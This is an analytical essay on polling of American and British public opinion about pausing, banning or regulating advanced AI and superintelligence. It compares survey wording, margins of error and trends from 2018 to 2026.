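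The Sentience Institute calls a ban a blunt tool that the public is willing to consider, and suggests that people may be more open to disruptive measures than commonly assumed. Its researchers registered predictions before the first AIMS wave in 2021. Pauketat and colleagues describe some results as surprisingly high compared with those predictions, but those results concern how much people attribute minds to AI and feel moral concern for it, not support for bans.

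### What the Future of Life Institute found

The AIMS statements did not let respondents say how long a ban should last. The Future of Life Institute's survey did, and it explained what it was asking about. Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 adults for the institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and described two kinds of AI to them:

- Expert-level AI can pursue complex goals independently and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. The examples included running a scientific research project from start to finish and treating patients as well as a specialist doctor.
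- Superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The examples included outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing even better AI systems.

The second description is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. Respondents also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They then read that proponents expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks".

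Respondents also rated arguments on both sides. Between 53% and 67% considered each listed benefit of superhuman AI a good reason to develop it, and between 61% and 66% considered each listed risk a good reason not to. These arguments gave respondents more information than most polls provide. If they rated the arguments before answering the policy questions, as the order of the report suggests, having just thought about human extinction and uncontrollable machines may have made them more cautious.

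The next table shows what respondents wanted for each kind of AI. The 34% is the difference between the published figures of 64% and 30%.

| Preferred course | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is safe and controllable | 40% | About 34% |
| Answers that the pollster classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

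Support for holding the technology back was seven points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI. The share who would never allow it was 13 points higher, while the share who would allow it on conditions was about six points lower. The prospect of a more capable system therefore mainly increased support for a permanent ban, and hardly changed the share who wanted development to go ahead.

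Hardin quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Tegmark appears to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". That includes about 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, and everyone whose answer was ambiguous or missing. The 64% who would forbid it, at least for now, is a better measure of opposition.

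The Future of Life Institute reports that only 12% of respondents opposed strong regulation. Since 73% supported heavy regulation and 64% supported an immediate pause, at least 37% supported both (73 + 64 − 100). They may have seen the pause as the first step towards regulation.

### Three results from the same voters

AIPI's poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 made people choose. It described three approaches and offered them two at a time:

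- Under no regulation, users would be responsible for any illegal activity, and the companies that produce AI models would face no new rules.
- Under mandatory standards, companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. These would have to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons, and prevent AI from "evading human control".
- Under a ban, building AI more powerful than any in existence would be illegal "for the time being", until research had proved such systems safe.

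In AIPI's results, voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8% and the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was standards instead of no regulation, though the description of the ban was almost identical.

Nobody has to be inconsistent to produce these results. Standards are the middle option, stricter than no regulation and looser than a ban, so suppose that nobody ranks them last. Among people who chose a side, 24% preferred the ban to standards, and these people must rank the ban first. Another 9% preferred no regulation to standards and must rank no regulation first. The other 67% rank standards first. Since 79% preferred the ban to no regulation, most of that 67% must have the ban as their second choice:

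| Order of preference | Share of those taking a side |
|---|---|
| Standards, ban, no regulation | 55% |
| Ban, standards, no regulation | 24% |
| Standards, no regulation, ban | 12% |
| No regulation, standards, ban | 9% |

The apparent contradiction comes from the people in the top row, who choose a ban when the only alternative is no rules at all, but choose standards when those are offered. The exact shares are only illustrative, because different people may have been unsure on each question. But if all 1,007 voters answered all three questions, as the published results suggest, at least 29% of the sample (63 + 66 − 100) chose the ban in one question and standards in the other.

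The 82% is the share who agreed, earlier in the questionnaire, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". 8% disagreed. The statement doesn't specify who should enforce this condition, so even someone who wants companies to regulate themselves could agree. It also came straight after a statement that there was "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI, which may have raised agreement.

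At least 48% of voters both agreed with that condition and preferred standards to a ban. They may well have thought the standards would meet the condition, since AIPI said the standards would stop AI from evading human control. The 82% therefore measures support for a goal, the 63% how many would accept a ban to avoid having no regulation, and the 21% how many prefer a ban to another way of making AI safe.

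The ban also covered far more than the statement did. It would have stopped companies from building any model more powerful than those of June 2026, including an ordinary chatbot only slightly better than the one before. Someone could want a permanent ban on superintelligence and still reject this broader ban. Nobody randomly assigned voters to a narrower version, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 82% and 21% comes from the ban's scope and how much from the alternative on offer.

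The wording probably favoured standards. The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but none of these three choices mentioned a drawback of standards, such as slower innovation or losing ground to China. When the poll included opposing arguments, 65% supported a formal safety review before release and 59% supported government testing for national security risks, compared with the 78% who preferred standards to no regulation. Those were different proposals, so the gap is only weak evidence that the wording raised support.

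The published questionnaire also lists the winning option second in all three pairs. People sometimes favour the last option they read, but that could not plausibly explain leads of 45 points or more.

AIPI found a smaller version of the same effect when it asked about data centres in the respondent's own community. Voters preferred banning them to allowing them without AI rules by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety and other requirements, support for the ban fell 19 points to 38%, with 47% against it. That is less than half the drop for the ban on more powerful AI. One possible reason is that people oppose local data centres because of noise or electricity prices, which rules for AI systems would not address.

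### Rules or a ban?

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) concludes that voters want rules rather than a ban, interpreting the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". AIPI's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports the same preference for binding rules in an earlier poll of 1,481 voters. In June 2026, voters preferred government-led to company-led standards by 62% to 24%.

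Supporters of a prohibition can reply that a ban until safety is shown is itself a rule. Governments routinely forbid companies to sell a new drug until trials show it is safe, and few people would call that a ban on medicine. The prohibition the Future of Life Institute called for in October 2025 is similarly conditional. On this view, the 82% who want companies to demonstrate control first have already endorsed the main part of the proposal.

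The two policies differ in what companies could do while nobody knows whether a system is safe. AIPI's standards would let a company keep building more powerful models as long as it put the required measures in place, whereas the ban would make it wait for the research. That difference could disappear for superintelligence. If no company knew how to stop a superintelligent system from evading human control, a standard that required this before training began would also prevent anyone from building one. AIPI's description did not say when companies would have to meet the standards, so voters could not tell how much the standards would restrict companies.

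AIPI's reading is convincing for the ban it tested. Three times as many voters chose standards as chose a general halt on more powerful AI, even though the question made clear that the halt was temporary. The result is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the poll didn't offer a ban on that alone. The more relevant choice would be between standards for all advanced AI and the same standards plus a ban on superintelligence until it can be controlled. That combination might well get more support than AIPI's ban did, since 64% told the Future of Life Institute that superhuman AI should be delayed or never developed, and 73% supported heavy regulation.

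### Is support for a ban growing?

No pollster appears to have published two results for the same question about banning superintelligence, and comparing different polls could support almost any conclusion about how opinion has changed. AIMS found 63% support in 2023 and the Future of Life Institute's survey found 64% two years later, which suggests no change. But the 64% includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe, and AIMS left out people with no opinion. Comparing the 63% with the 30% who would never allow it suggests that support has roughly halved, while comparing the 63% with AIPI's 82% suggests a rise of 19 points.

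The Future of Life Institute's next survey, *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), does not allow a clean comparison with its 2025 results. It asked 1,004 likely voters in February 2026 to choose between pairs of opposing statements, whereas the earlier survey questioned all adults and offered a range of answers. The Data for Progress poll of September 2026 also does not allow a clean comparison, because its question combined a ban with a pause.

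Only the ban on sentient AI shows a real trend in support, which rose by eight points between 2021 and 2024 in the main AIMS survey. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* that the first half of that rise, up to 2023, was not statistically significant. They compared 93 measures from before and after ChatGPT's release and corrected for the number of comparisons. Only nine had changed significantly, including a rise in how threatening people found AI.

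The 2023 supplement shows how much answers to this question depend on the survey context. In April and May, 62% of the main survey's respondents supported a global ban on developing sentient AI. About 70% did in the supplement, which the researchers ran between May and July with the same kind of sample. The margin of error for that difference is roughly four points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

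Pauketat and colleagues describe the main survey's framing as moral and the supplement's as focused on risk and safety. People who have been answering questions about human extinction may be more willing to ban a new kind of AI than people who have been considering how to treat it. The two surveys were only weeks apart, but the eight-point gap between them is as large as the whole rise from 2021 to 2024. Adding the supplement's 70% to the main series would make support appear to jump in mid-2023 and then fall by 2024, although it was still rising in the main survey.

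## Did American attitudes to AI sour after ChatGPT?

Yes, and most of the change happened within a few months. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% to 52%, and it has stayed near that level since. Answers to questions about harm and jobs became more negative again between 2025 and 2026.

These questions measure general attitudes, not views on policy. No known poll from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 asked about pausing AI, so polls cannot show directly whether support for a pause rose at the same time. Surveys that measured both concern about AI and support for slowing it give some indirect evidence.

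### Opinion before ChatGPT

In a June 2018 YouGov survey for GovAI, 41% of Americans supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% took neither side and 10% didn't know. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) explains that respondents first read a definition of AI and five examples of its use, picked at random from a list of 14. Most of the examples were useful or harmless, such as blocking spam, translating languages and diagnosing skin cancer, which may have raised support.

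Respondents were less keen on "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. 31% supported developing it and 27% opposed it, while 34% expected it to be bad for humanity and 26% good. In the same survey, 82% agreed that AI, robots or both need careful management. Much of the caution found in later polls therefore already existed before ChatGPT.

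A CNBC survey suggests the same. *Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that 69% of adults were uncomfortable with AI in October 2023, up ten points from 2016. A majority was therefore already uncomfortable in 2016, and two readings seven years apart can't show when the rise happened.

From 2020, the sociologist Jason Jones asked Americans every week, "How much do you oppose or support the development of Artificial Intelligence?", on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) gives an average of 4.48 for 14 April 2022, with a margin of error of about 0.36. In 82 weeks the average never fell below the midpoint of 4.

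Jones published the last update to his weekly series in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, and began a daily series in April 2024. Neither series covers the two years in between, so they can't show how attitudes changed just after the release.

### The jump of 2023

The Pew Research Center has the best poll series spanning ChatGPT's release. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

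| Fieldwork | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the earlier surveys were about as precise, the margin of error for the change between any two surveys is about 2.5 points. The 14-point rise between December 2022 and August 2023 is more than five times that margin, while the changes since then are all within it.

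Pew's 2021 question began with a short description of AI, which Pew dropped before the December 2022 survey. This change is unlikely to explain the jump, which came after that survey.

Most of the newly concerned probably came from the people with mixed feelings. The "equally concerned and excited" group shrank by ten points, while the "more excited" group, which was only 18% in 2021, shrank by five. Pew surveyed different samples, so some people may have moved from excitement to mixed feelings while others moved from mixed feelings to concern.

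ChatGPT had been public for about two weeks when Pew did its December 2022 survey, and many respondents may not have heard of it. Over the next seven months, ChatGPT became famous, OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement about extinction. Timing alone does not show which of these events, if any, caused the jump. A slow loss of faith in technology is a less likely cause, because concern rose by only one percentage point between 2021 and 2022.

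Opinion in Switzerland also worsened over a similar period. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares a survey of 1,514 people in January and February 2022 with one of 1,488 people in July and August 2023. Acceptance of AI fell significantly in four of seven decision-making scenarios, and more people wanted human oversight. The Swiss results make a purely American cause, such as domestic politics, less likely. But this is also a before-and-after comparison, with no group of people who had neither used ChatGPT nor heard about it, so it cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change.

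Jones and the computer scientist Steven Skiena found no significant change in Americans' views on whether anyone should build a computer system able to perform any intellectual task a human can. They asked nearly 500 Americans in March 2021 and a similar number in April 2023, and both groups weakly favoured building one, according to Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024).

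That comparison could have missed a real decline. The researchers recruited the first group through Google Surveys, which Google closed in late 2022, and the second through Prolific. When the Sentience Institute compared survey panels in 2024, Prolific users saw less risk in AI than people on other panels. The groups were also so small that a change of up to six points in the share in favour would not have been statistically significant.

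The closest thing to a policy question asked both before and after ChatGPT's release is the AIMS survey's question about banning sentient AI. Support for a ban did not rise significantly between 2021 and spring 2023. Pew may have found a stronger reaction because it asked about AI in daily life, where people were starting to encounter chatbots, while sentient AI remained hypothetical.

### A turning point in spring 2025

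Jones's daily series starts too late to show the jump but shows what came after it. Every day since 18 April 2024, 11 Americans recruited through Prolific have rated their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Jones scores the seven possible answers from −3 to +3. By the end of May 2026 he had 8,551 responses from 766 days.

One day's average is almost useless by itself, since with 11 people it has a margin of error of about one point on a scale of six, so Jones looks at longer periods. The average fell from 0.99 over the first 30 days to 0.46 over the last 30. On balance, people still supported further development, but less than before.

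He gives margins of error of about 0.05 for these two averages, which seems far too small for roughly 330 respondents each. His comparison of men and women implies that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6, which would make each margin a little under 0.2 and the margin for the difference about 0.25. The fall of 0.53 is still twice that last figure.

Jones estimates that support rose by about 0.41 points a year until 18 April 2025 and then fell by about 0.98 points a year. The estimates come from a segmented regression, which smooths out daily noise by fitting two straight lines to the data and estimating when they meet. The date has a standard error of 19 days, so the turn could have come at any time from mid-March to late May. Jones calls this analysis speculative, and if the change was gradual, two straight lines describe it only crudely.

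His sample is not nationally representative. Only about 5% of respondents were 65 or older, and support fell faster among younger people. The yearly fall was 0.09 points smaller for each additional ten years of age, a difference of nearly 0.4 points a year between people aged 25 and 65. A sample with more older people would probably have shown a smaller fall.

We can't tell from the old weekly series and the new daily one whether support was higher or lower after ChatGPT, because Jones had changed the question. The old one asked whether people supported or opposed AI development, and the new one asked whether they agreed with a statement in its favour. People's tendency to agree would have raised the later scores. If the two series are joined, support appears to double between April 2022 (4.48 on the old scale, or 0.48 on the new one) and spring 2024, then return to its old level by May 2026.

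### Harm and jobs in 2025 and 2026

Other pollsters found that opinion worsened after spring 2025. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The table shows this and other recent changes, with the margin of error for each.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Change | Margin for the difference |
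|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited, June 2025 to June 2026 | 50% | 52% | +2 | ±2.5 |
| Pew: AI will lead to fewer jobs, August 2024 to June 2026 | 64% | 71% | +7 | ±2.4 |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life, April 2025 to March 2026 | 44% | 55% | +11 | ±4.7 |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in education, same dates | 54% | 64% | +10 | ±4.6 |
| Quinnipiac: AI will reduce job opportunities, same dates | 56% | 70% | +14 | ±4.5 |
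| Quinnipiac: government does too little to regulate AI, same dates | 69% | 74% | +5 | ±4.2 |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good, 2025 to 2026 | 31% | 39% | +8 | ±3.2 |
| Gallup: trust businesses to use AI responsibly, 2025 to 2026 | 31% | 27% | −4 | ±3.1 |
| Gallup: AI will reduce jobs, 2025 to 2026 | 73% | 79% | +6 | ±2.9 |
| Economist/YouGov: AI will reduce jobs, September 2025 to February 2026 | – | 63% | Not significant | About ±4.6 |

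The margins for Pew and Quinnipiac assume that the earlier survey was as precise as the later one. The margins for Gallup and YouGov assume a design effect of 1.8, with 3,000 respondents in each year for Gallup and 1,550 respondents for YouGov.

The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected more harm than good rose 11 points, partly because fewer people had no opinion. That group fell from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. Among people with an opinion, the share who expected more harm rose from 54% in 2025 to 62% in 2026, which is still more than the margin of error of about five points for that change.

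Americans became more negative about AI while using it more. The share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% between Quinnipiac's two polls. But the share who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI was 47% in Quinnipiac University (2025) and 45% a year later.

The evidence on trust is weaker. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. The four-point fall is only just larger than its margin of error, and the unrounded fall could have been nearer three points. Trust had risen gradually over the previous two years and remained higher than in 2023 and 2024. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about trust in the information AI produces changed little.

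Three pollsters found a clear rise in pessimism about jobs, but the Economist/YouGov poll did not. In mid-February 2026, 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, with no significant change since September 2025 (YouGov, 2026). The main reason for the difference may be that YouGov's polls were only five months apart. If Quinnipiac's 14-point rise had been steady, about six points of it would have come in those five months, only slightly more than YouGov's margin of error. Most of the rise may also have come before September.

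The two pollsters' results are otherwise close. About 18% of YouGov's respondents took no position on jobs, compared with 5% of Quinnipiac's. Among those who did, 77% of YouGov's respondents and 74% of Quinnipiac's expected fewer jobs.

Answers to Pew's concern question barely changed, while expectations of harm rose in polls by Quinnipiac, Gallup and AP-NORC. One possible reason for the difference is that Pew asks only whether people feel more concerned or more excited. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now deeply worried would give the same answer both times. Pessimism rose by seven points on Pew's own question about jobs, which also suggests that people became gloomier about AI's consequences without changing their answer to the broader question.

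The starting date also matters. Quinnipiac published its first poll on 16 April 2025, two days before Jones's estimated turning point, so it measured change from a time when opinion was unusually favourable. Gallup did too, and its national figure for harm in 2026 was only back to about its 2023 level.

Young adults are an exception. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The national share, by contrast, is not well above its 2023 level. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) describes the same trend among young adults, and Jones found it on Prolific. The three sources used different panels and questions, so a quirk of one pollster's method is unlikely to explain the trend.

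As with the jump of 2023, the timing does not establish the cause. Jones found that Republicans' support for AI development overtook Democrats' in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and Congress, and suggests that people may like a powerful technology more when their party is in charge. That could help explain a growing gap between the parties, but not a fall in support across the whole sample. The odds that a respondent would mention water or electricity when explaining their answer were about 6.5 times higher each year than the year before. This shows that a new complaint was spreading, though people who already disliked AI may have just picked up a new reason.

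### Does concern go with support for slowing AI?

People who see more risk in AI are much more likely to want it slowed. Bullock and colleagues used the 2023 AIMS supplement to compare perceived risk with support for slowing AI and for banning advanced forms of it. They measured perceived risk by averaging responses to four statements, on whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm the respondent, other Americans and future generations.

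Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for bans, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. After the researchers adjusted for demographic traits, exposure to AI, and trust in governments, companies and AI, a person one standard deviation higher in perceived risk was still about 0.49 standard deviations higher in support for slowing AI and 0.59 higher in support for bans.

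Agreement bias probably inflates these figures. Agreeing with any of the four risk statements meant seeing danger, and agreeing with any of the three ban statements meant supporting a ban. The bias should affect the slowdown score less because one of its three statements opposed regulation. That score's correlation with risk was nearly as strong as the ban score's, so the bias can't account for most of the link.

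Trust in AI companies matters less. After the same adjustments, people one standard deviation higher in trust were only 0.14 standard deviations lower in support for slowing AI, and were no less likely to support bans. Even if the four-point fall in trust in businesses that Gallup found was real, it should have had little effect on support for a slowdown.

A correlation between concern about AI and support for slowing it, measured at one time, does not prove that rising concern increases support. People who already want AI slowed may be quicker to agree that it is dangerous, or a general suspicion of technology may cause both views. A better test would be to ask the same people about both in different years, but no such survey appears to exist.

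Quinnipiac's polls come closest, although each used a different sample. The share expecting AI to do harm in daily life rose by 11 points, and the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose by five, barely more than the margin of error. Demand for regulation had less room to grow because it was already at 69%. More regulation would also not necessarily slow AI down.

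A rough calculation suggests that Pew's 14-point jump in 2023 would have raised support for slowing AI by about six points. If feelings about AI follow a bell curve, the jump is a shift of about 0.35 standard deviations. Multiplying by 0.49 gives a shift of about 0.17 standard deviations in support. In mid-2023, 71% of AIMS respondents with an opinion supported government regulation to slow AI, so the figure before the jump would have been about 65%. On the same assumptions, Quinnipiac's 11-point rise would add another four or five points.

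The calculation assumes that Pew's and Quinnipiac's questions measure the same thing as the AIMS risk score, and that concern drives support. If support also drives concern, the effects would be smaller than calculated. Even effects of the calculated size would be hard to detect in the existing polls, where differences in wording and method produced an 18-point spread in support for a pause within a single month.

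Many Americans evidently want AI to develop further but would also accept a halt to its most advanced forms until stronger rules are in place. Jones concludes from his series that rapid progress since 2024 has "not yet" made Americans want to pause AI, but he never asked them about a pause. In summer 2025, when his fitted line was still at about +1, Verasight found 67% support for a temporary pause.

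## What has happened to opinion in Britain?

No pollster appears to have asked the British public the same question about pausing, slowing or banning AI in two different years. The closest comparison comes from two YouGov polls for the campaign group ControlAI, taken 15 months apart. Both found 60% support for banning AI that is smarter than humans. The British public's answers to repeated questions about AI in general have become more negative, most recently between 2025 and 2026.

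The table lists the main British results in order of date, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Fieldwork | Pollster and sample | Proposal or opinion | Support | Oppose | Unsure or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–14 March 2023 | Public First, 2,003 adults | Banning new research into AI is a good idea | 20% | – | – |
| 18–19 October 2023 | YouGov for ControlAI | An international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% | – | – |
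| 18–19 October 2023 | YouGov for ControlAI | Slowing the increase in AI capabilities | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| 18–19 October 2023 | YouGov for ControlAI | Preventing AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities | 74% | – | – |
| Spring 2024 | Public First, UK adults | Banning new research into AI now | 17% | 40% | 43% |
| Spring 2024 | Public First, UK adults | Slowing the development of advanced AI | 40% | 45% (same pace or faster) | 15% |
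| Spring 2024 | Public First, UK adults | Responsible development, even if China takes the lead | 43% | 39% (stay at the frontier) | 18% |
| 16–17 January 2025 | YouGov for ControlAI, 2,344 adults | Outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% | – | – |
| 16–17 January 2025 | YouGov for ControlAI, 2,344 adults | Halting the quick development of superintelligence | 73% | – | – |
| 16–17 January 2025 | YouGov for ControlAI, 2,344 adults | Making developers prove that systems are safe before release | 87% | – | – |
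| Late 2025 | Ada Lovelace Institute | Safety should come before speed, even if development slows | 89% | – | – |
| December 2025 | YouGov for Diffusion, 2,911 adults | AI is developing "too fast" | 65% | 2% (too slowly) | 33% |
| 16–29 April 2026 | Opinium for King's College London, 2,000 people aged 16 and over | Regulating AI companies closely, even if development slows | 66% | – | – |

None of these polls asked about the open letter's six-month pause. Public First's 2024 report refers to "a pause on new research", but its poll asked about a ban. In the United States, a ban was far less popular than a temporary pause. Britain's 20% is therefore weak evidence of how many Britons would have supported the letter's proposal.

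### Two polls for ControlAI

ControlAI paid for both YouGov polls and used the results to press for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that ControlAI published the 2025 results alongside a statement from 16 British lawmakers calling for new laws on superintelligence. The next table compares the items that appear in both ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) and its *2025 Poll Results* (2025). The 2025 trust figure comes from Perrigo. The margins of error assume a design effect of 1.8 and samples of equal size.

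| Item | October 2023 | January 2025 | Change | Margin for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on smarter-than-human AI | 60% | 60% | 0 | ±3.8 |
| No rapid development of superhuman AI | 74% | 73% | −1 | ±3.4 |
| Companies liable for harm from AI | 79% | 82% | +3 | ±3.0 |
| Trust in technology chief executives | 12% | 9% | −3 | ±2.4 |

The results on advanced AI barely changed between 2023 and 2025, but this is not good evidence of stable opinion because ControlAI's summaries only paraphrase the questions, which may have differed. The 2023 summary describes a ban through an international treaty, while the 2025 summary describes outlawing the development of such systems and does not mention a treaty.

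A treaty would also bind the United States and China, which answers the objection that a ban would only let other countries take the lead. If respondents in 2025 had only a British law in mind, support could have risen slightly even though the figure stayed at 60%. The fall in trust is also uncertain, because ControlAI describes the 12% as people with "much or little trust" in technology chief executives but uses "little to no trust" for the opposite group.

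In each poll, fewer people supported banning smarter-than-human AI than preventing the rapid development of superintelligence. The gap was 14 points in 2023 and 13 points in January 2025, so at least 13% of respondents in each poll wanted to prevent rapid development but did not support a ban. Some of them may have wanted to delay such systems until someone could show that they were safe.

Support for a prohibition also depended on what the AI might do. In 2025, 75% supported prohibiting AI that could escape from its environment, compared with 63% for AI that could make itself smarter or more powerful. An AI that escapes is clearly out of control, whereas respondents could imagine a smarter-than-human AI curing diseases.

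Perrigo describes the 87% result as support for a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, while ControlAI describes it as support for "a safety regime for AI development". A requirement that applies only before release would let a company build a superintelligent system and use it internally. Someone could support that requirement without wanting to slow or stop any research.

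ControlAI asked about a general slowdown only in the 2023 poll, and 57% were in favour. Slightly more supported a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI, although a ban sounds more drastic. Respondents may have thought of existing, useful products when they read about slowing "AI capabilities", and of a threat when they read about machines smarter than people.

### What changed between Public First's two rounds

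Public First polled the British public about AI in March 2023, just before the open letter, and again in spring 2024, before the prime minister called that year's general election. It ran the 2024 round with the Center for Data Innovation, part of the technology think tank ITIF. ITIF's *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024) says the American survey in that round took place in May and was meant to track changes since 2023.

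The table compares answers to questions that had the same or nearly the same wording in Public First's *What does the public think about AI? UK, 2023* and its 2024 report. If the 2024 sample also had about 2,000 people, the margin of error for each change is about four points.

| Question | March 2023 | Spring 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing faster than expected | 38% | 54% | +16 |
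| AI will be as smart as a human by the end of the 2030s | 49% | 47% | −2 |
| AI is already as smart as a human | 21% | 20% | −1 |
| AI will increase unemployment | 64% | 66% | +2 |
| Governments should try to stop AI taking human jobs | 57% | 56% | −1 |

Many more Britons were surprised by the pace of AI in 2024. This was the only change larger than the margin of error. They did not expect human-level AI any sooner, or think it more likely that AI would cause job losses. As in the United States, surprise at the pace of AI is a poor predictor of whether people want it slowed.

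Public First also reports that Britons had become about a fifth more likely to choose negative emotions when describing how they feel about AI. This is a relative increase. In 2023, 17% said they felt scared, so a rise of a fifth in that answer would be between three and four percentage points.

Public First changed its answer options between 2023 and 2024, so the apparent fall in support for banning new AI research, from 20% to 17%, may not reflect a change in opinion. The 2023 figure is the share who thought a ban was a good idea. In 2024, people could also say that a policy was unnecessary now but might be needed later, and some who would have called a ban a good idea in 2023 might have chosen that option. About half the public was open to a ban either immediately or at some point. Support would seem to have risen if the 20% were compared with that figure instead of the 17%.

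Polls on extinction risk have a similar problem. In 2023, 21% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years. In 2024, 24% saw a greater than 10% chance that a superintelligence would do so. The three-point rise is within the margin of error, and the later question described a more powerful kind of AI.

In 2024, Public First found that 40% wanted to slow the development of advanced AI, 35% wanted to keep the same pace and 10% wanted to accelerate. ControlAI's October 2023 poll found higher support for a slowdown, at 57%, but its respondents could only support or oppose the proposal, or say that they didn't know.

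Among ControlAI's respondents who took a side, 70% wanted a slowdown (57 ÷ 81). The comparable figure for Public First is 47% if people who preferred the current pace are counted as opponents of a slowdown (40 ÷ 85), and 80% if they are excluded (40 ÷ 50). ControlAI's result is between these two figures, so the polls are not evidence that support fell between October 2023 and spring 2024.

More people opposed superintelligence than supported a slowdown. In Public First's 2024 poll, 51% thought trying to create a superintelligence was a bad idea and 21% thought it was a good one. At least 11% therefore called it a bad idea without choosing slower development. Many of them may not have connected the two, since 40% of the sample said they had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying to build superintelligence.

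### Britain and the United States in the same survey

Public First asked Americans many of the same questions, so its polls offer the best direct comparison of the two countries. The table uses the British reports and Public First's American reports for 2023 and 2024. Differences of more than about four points exceed sampling noise.

| Question | Britain | United States | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
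| 2023: banning new AI research is a good idea | 20% | 24% | −4 |
| 2023: support a new regulator for AI models | 62% | 50% | +12 |
| 2023: AI is developing faster than expected | 38% | 42% | −4 |
| 2023: AI will increase unemployment | 64% | 53% | +11 |
| 2023: worried about AI over the next fifty years | 49% | 56% | −7 |
| 2023: real risk that AI causes a breakdown of civilisation | 20% | 28% | −8 |
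| 2024: creating a superintelligence is a good idea | 21% | 23% | −2 |
| 2024: AI as smart as a human by the end of the 2030s | 47% | 55% | −8 |

In 2023, Britons were less worried than Americans about AI as a danger to civilisation and more worried about jobs. They were slightly less likely to favour banning research but much more likely to want a regulator. Part of the difference over a regulator may come from people's opinions of the agencies Public First compared it to, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency in Britain and the Food and Drug Administration in the United States. Britons may also be more comfortable with regulation of any industry.

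The American report for 2023 contains some copying errors. Its summary gives 63% support for banning AI tools in exams, the same as in Britain, but the main text gives 55%. The items in the table do not appear to be affected, but other figures that match exactly in the American and British summaries may also be errors.

Public First found that 33% of Americans favoured slowing AI in March 2023, and 40% of Britons did in spring 2024. The seven-point gap could reflect a difference between the countries, a change in opinion during the year, or the fact that the British question was part of a discussion of superintelligence. In Britain, 60% supported banning smarter-than-human AI, close to the 63% and 64% that two American surveys found in 2023 and 2025.

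By the end of 2025, the two publics also had similar views on the pace of AI. Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI* reports that in December 2025, 65% of UK adults said AI was developing too fast and 2% said it was too slow. Pew found 63% and 2% in the United States two months later. YouGov collected the UK data, and Diffusion, a research and communications group, ran the project with the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation.

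Diffusion interviewed extra people from some ethnic minorities and from marginal constituencies, then gave them less weight in the national results. This helps explain why its survey of 2,911 people has a margin of error of 2.7 points, about the same as a simple random sample of 1,320. That is still precise enough to show that a clear majority thought AI was moving too fast. But no earlier British poll on the same question is available, so the survey cannot show whether that majority had grown.

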